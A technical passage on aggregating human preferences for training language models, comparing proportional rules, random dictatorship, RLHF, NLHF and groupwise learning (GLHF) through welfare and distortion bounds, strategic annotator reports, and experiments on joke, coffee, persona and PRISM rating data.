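A policy can be perfectly proportional by first choices and still produce low average welfare. In the earlier example with ten responses, nine equal groups each have a different favourite, and everyone ranks a plain answer second. Suppose people value their favourite at 1, the plain answer at 0.9 and the rest at 0. Random dictatorship is perfectly proportional by first choices, but it never produces the plain answer. Each person gets their favourite one time in nine and a response they value at 0 otherwise, so average welfare is 0.11. Always giving the plain answer would raise it to 0.9.

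The problem shows up under proportional fairness, since switching to the plain answer would multiply everyone's utility by 8.1. Kim and colleagues' rule produces the plain answer 47 percent of the time, because that answer has high win rates, and average welfare is 0.48. RLHF does best here. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the Borda rule favours compromises that no group strongly objects to, although critics complain that it also favours bland responses.

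In the all-or-nothing example, where no good compromise exists, a lottery still gives people a response they don't want 48 percent of the time. Regular users get their share of useful responses over many conversations, but someone who asks a single important question may not get one. A policy with access to each user's group could serve everyone.

### Facts and harmful requests

Proportionality makes little sense for factual questions. In the earlier example of 101 annotators who each have a 70 percent chance of recognising the right answer, the majority is almost always right, but random dictatorship would give the wrong answer 30 percent of the time.

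Proportionality also gives people a share of influence even when they want something harmful. In the earlier joke example, 95 percent of users slightly prefer a joke that mocks a small religious group, but the harmless joke would please everyone. A policy proportional to first choices picks the mocking joke 95 percent of the time. Even the policy with a perfect proportional fairness score picks it 70 percent of the time. If the model must always tell the same joke, however, Nash welfare favours the harmless one.

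A developer can first remove unacceptable responses and then divide influence only among the rest. But someone has to decide which responses are unacceptable, and proportionality provides no criterion for that.

### Strategic reporting

Proportional rules are better at limiting what annotators can gain by lying. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 percent of annotators rank three responses x, y, z, 45 percent rank them y, x, z, and 25 percent rank them z, x, y. The 45 percent can falsely rank x last to help y, their favourite.

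| Method (no distance limit) | Probability of y with honest reports | Probability of y after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0% | 100% |
| NLHF | 0% | 40% |
| Proportional rule | 36% | 45% |
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 45% |

Under the proportional rule, the lie raises y's probability, but only to the group's true share. In general, a group with share w can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2. In the film experiment, one group's lies raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule at η = 1.

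Random dictatorship removes the incentive, because a person's report matters only if the lottery selects them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when utilities are linear in a response's features, a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as random dictatorship. This doesn't contradict the finding that pairwise data are insufficient, because their model only chooses between two given options.

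However, Ebadian and colleagues show that any rule under which nobody can gain by lying has a proportional fairness distortion of at least order √m, compared with log m for the best rule overall.

### Where a proportional share is most defensible

The case for proportional sampling is strongest for matters of taste with many harmless answers and no obvious compromise, such as story ideas, names or images. Users often return with similar requests, so each group actually receives its share, and an unwanted answer does little harm. In their paper on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues also recommend sampling for creative work, but they suggest a slate of answers for open-ended advice and policy questions.

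They are more cautious about highly contested or sensitive issues, where they consider it often safer to give a neutral answer or refuse than to reflect the population's views. This is a good objection to sampling. Someone who asks whether a country should have compulsory military service and receives one side's case at random is poorly informed, even if the odds matched each side's share of the population. A slate that gives the main arguments on each side avoids that problem, but the number of places a view gets should depend on how good its arguments are as well as how many people hold it.

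## How much welfare is lost when utilities are measured?

Most of the welfare losses described so far are bounds, or come from invented populations, because comparisons don't contain utilities. But in some datasets people have rated every option on a numerical scale, so researchers can treat the ratings as utilities and use them to simulate comparisons. They then give an aggregation rule only the comparisons, and use the ratings to calculate how much average welfare it loses relative to the maximum. That maximum is easy to find because, as Halpern and colleagues note, anyone who has the utilities can maximise average welfare directly.

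This approach assumes that a point on the scale is worth the same to everyone, despite the problems with rating scales described earlier. Researchers also have to choose a zero, usually the lowest possible rating.

### Voting rules on rated jokes

*Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) tested voting rules on Jester, a dataset of joke ratings from −10 to 10. Each of 1,000 runs used 100 people who had rated the same eight jokes. The researchers added 10 to every rating, rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one, and ran most of the rules on the rankings alone.

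| Rule | Average loss ratio | Share of the possible gain over a random joke that the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.007 | About 5% |
| Plurality | 1.049 | About 31% |
| Random dictatorship | 1.135 | About 80% |
| Lottery by Boutilier and colleagues | 1.166 | About 95% |

The Borda rule lost less than 1 percent of the best achievable welfare, although its distortion is unbounded when people rank without errors. With random errors, Alipour and Goyal's bound for it is still about 5 at β = 5. The lottery lost much more welfare, even though its worst case is nearly optimal. The researchers explain that people largely agreed about the jokes, so simple rules did well and randomising mostly added bad choices. This result is mildly encouraging for RLHF, whose rewards follow the Borda order, but the test used complete rankings of only eight options.

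The last column, calculated from the published ratios, shows how much depends on the zero. Picking a joke at random would give a ratio of about 1.18, so even a rule that ignored everyone would look fairly good. Measured from that starting point, random dictatorship gives up most of what a rule could gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at random choice from the start, and found that random dictatorship lost 26 percent of the best achievable welfare on language-model responses and between 16 and 42 percent across their four datasets. (They estimated utilities from choices between two options, so the joke figures are only roughly comparable.)

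The joke study was mainly about voting in two stages, in which separate groups each pick a joke and those picks then decide the winner. With two groups, the ratio was 1.017 even when each group used its members' exact ratings, so splitting people up lost more welfare than replacing their ratings with rankings. *The distortion of distributed voting* (2019), an earlier test on the same dataset, also found that losses grew with the number of groups. Developers who let small panels settle each label by majority vote before pooling the labels may see a similar loss.

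### When the model knows its users

In the joke study, everyone gets the same joke, but a chatbot with user accounts can adapt to each person's settings, instructions and earlier conversations. In the earlier example, two equal groups each want a different response. A policy that distinguishes between them has a distortion of 1/2 against the usual single-policy benchmark. This is better than 1, which is supposed to be the perfect score.

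Brodkey and colleagues compare a policy with the best single policy for each group of users. The developer names the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to. If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run NLHF separately on each. But a 50-year-old parent may belong to both a group for people over 45 and a group for parents, but can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would avoid this conflict, but 20 groups can produce over a million combinations, most with too few people to learn from.

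Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns from one comparison per user:

1. Each group gets its own policy and a weight. All of these policies start at the reference policy.
2. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the policies of that user's groups according to their weights. It then shows the user two responses and records the choice.
3. Each of the user's groups updates its policy towards the winner and away from the loser, within the distance limit. The group's weight rises if its policy did better than the mixture on that comparison, and falls if it did worse.
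4. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds, so people with different memberships can receive different distributions over responses.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no single permitted policy beats GLHF's by more than a tiny margin in any group. NLHF has this property only for the population as a whole. The inequality behind NLHF's guarantee then applies within each group, so every group's distortion is at most about κ, or 2.53 at β = 5. No method can guarantee lower distortion in general, because group membership may be unrelated to what people prefer.

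The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but the constants are large. With four options, six groups and a distance limit of 0.5, the theorem requires about 190,000 users to ensure with 95 percent confidence that no rival wins more than 55 percent of comparisons in the whole population. For a group containing a seventh of the population, it requires more than 1.3 million.

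A guarantee for every group also doesn't imply the same guarantee for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A to the second type and B to the others achieves half of the possible welfare in each group, but only a third overall. A developer can avoid this by adding a group that contains everyone.

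### A better bound when a group agrees

The factor κ allows for any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound that improves as members agree more. It uses each person's shortfall, which is the utility of their favourite response minus the utility they actually get. Write S(π) for a group's average shortfall under GLHF's policy, and S\* for its average shortfall under the best single policy for the group. With unlimited comparisons,

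$$S(\pi)\ \le\ \kappa\,S^*$$

The proof applies the earlier inequality to shortfalls instead of utilities. If all members share a favourite and the distance limit allows the policy to produce it every time, S\* is zero, so GLHF loses nothing. Approximate agreement also helps. If members' favourites are worth 0.80 to them on average and the best single policy gives them 0.75, S\* is 0.05. At β = 5, S(π) is then at most 0.127, so the group's average welfare is at least 0.673 and the distortion is at most 1.11, far below 2.53.

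Like regret, this bound requires people's utilities to share a common unit but not a common zero. It also applies to ordinary NLHF if the whole population is treated as one group. In the earlier coin-flip population, it limits the loss of average welfare to about 0.123. A rule that picks the wrong response there loses 0.119, so the bound is nearly tight.

### Four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369 for the analysis. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work from home.

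Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and the coffee they had rated higher always won, with ties settled at random. The reference policy served all four coffees equally often. Under the distance limit of 0.5, no policy, including each group's benchmark, could serve any one coffee more than about 73 percent of the time. In each run, the methods learned from nine-tenths of the people, and the researchers used the remaining tenth's ratings to measure welfare. They then averaged the distortion of each run's worst-off group over 5,000 runs.

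| Method | Mean worst-group distortion, coffee | Mean worst-group distortion, six answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

(The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.)

For the coffee drinkers as a whole, NLHF had a distortion of 1.005, which put it within 1 percent of the best single policy. It did this well even though the theory gave no guarantee, since the comparisons contained no errors and κ was therefore infinite. GLHF did slightly better than the best single policy, with a distortion of 0.992, because it could treat people differently.

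NLHF and the single-group version of GLHF both raised average welfare above that of the uniform policy, but they lowered it for several groups. The worst-off group would have been better off with no training. The welfare gaps between these methods and GLHF were largest for older people, women and people with less expertise. In the sample set aside for choosing groups, these three groups' preferences between pairs of coffees tended to be the opposite of the population's. When the distance limit was loosened, welfare under NLHF rose for the population as a whole but fell for these groups.

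The size of the gap depends on which groups the researchers chose. They chose partly by judgment, after exploring the data, and deliberately included some groups that disagreed with the majority. Random groups of the same size would probably have shown a much smaller gap. GLHF also had group membership data that NLHF lacked. The single-group version of GLHF did about as badly as NLHF, so the improvement comes from that data rather than from a better way of combining votes.

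The assumption that a rating point is worth the same to everyone may also fail, for example if novices use the scale more cautiously than experts. Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic differences of this kind in harm ratings, where more consistent raters also gave higher scores. The experiment also can't test whether people choose what is good for them, because it simulated their choices from the same ratings it used to measure welfare.

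### Six answers to one question

The second experiment used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct and varied in technical detail and writing style, and two were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, played 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. As each persona, it rated every answer 104 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers combined ratings from separate runs into artificial respondents with one rating per answer, and analyzed 1,497 of them.

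GLHF again had the lowest worst-group distortion, but here the uniform policy was clearly the worst, partly because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time. Training a single policy for everyone therefore helped even the worst-off group. This setting is probably closer to ordinary chatbot use, where many possible responses are bad for everyone, than a choice between four coffees that are all drinkable.

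However, the result is weak evidence about people. The groups were based on traits in the persona descriptions, such as a preference for expressive writing. The model followed those same descriptions when rating, so group membership was bound to predict the ratings. Real users' ages or settings may reveal far less about which answer they would like. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that one model's ratings of six answers don't measure human preferences. Neither experiment involved training a language model, which would have to generalise across prompts and an unlimited range of responses.

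### Adding errors to the choices

Brodkey and colleagues repeated both experiments with choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 4, worst-group distortion in the coffee study was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. For the six answers, the figures were 1.06 and 1.32. At this β, κ is 2.07, so GLHF's measured distortion was far below its worst case.

At β = 1/2, people make more errors, picking the worst possible option over the best 38 percent of the time. In theory aggregation should be easy here, since κ is only 1.02, but GLHF's measured worst-group distortion was 1.13 for coffee and 1.53 for the six answers. These figures are higher because κ is calculated for unlimited comparisons, while each run had at most about 3,000. In the coffee study, the untrained policy did slightly better than GLHF at this level of noise.

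Sampling error therefore outweighed the loss that the theory describes. The figures at β = 1/2 come from choosing pairs uniformly at random. In the error-free runs, GLHF did better when one option in each pair came from its current policy. On the six answers, it then needed about half as many comparisons to match the final result of random pairing. This improvement was still small compared with the benefit of knowing users' groups.

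### Ratings of language models

Measuring the average welfare of a single response requires several people to rate it, and an average of only a few ratings can easily mislead. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, three people judged each response. The most accepted response to each prompt had an average acceptance rate of 89 percent, compared with 65 percent for a random one. Independent judgments at the same overall rate would have produced about 86 percent for the most accepted response, so nearly all of the apparent gain from choosing it could be luck.

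*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 68,371 rated responses from 21 language models. Participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because these also express intensity, though they acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so most responses have only one rater, and average ratings are more reliable for a whole model than for a single response.

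They then measured how welfare depends on who gives the feedback. In each simulation, a sample of participants picked the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited a wider population. Samples of 10 people picked a worse model more often than samples of 100. Samples drawn only from men tended to pick models that suited other people less well.

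The results for the United States resemble those of the coffee experiment. Models picked by samples of 100 white participants served the whole population at least as well as models picked by representative samples, but served non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white samples.

When participants saw four models' responses to their opening prompt, the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of receiving the highest rating. Even if a developer measures average ratings perfectly, serving everyone with one model therefore leaves many people with a response they like less than another, and distortion measured against its usual benchmark does not include this loss.
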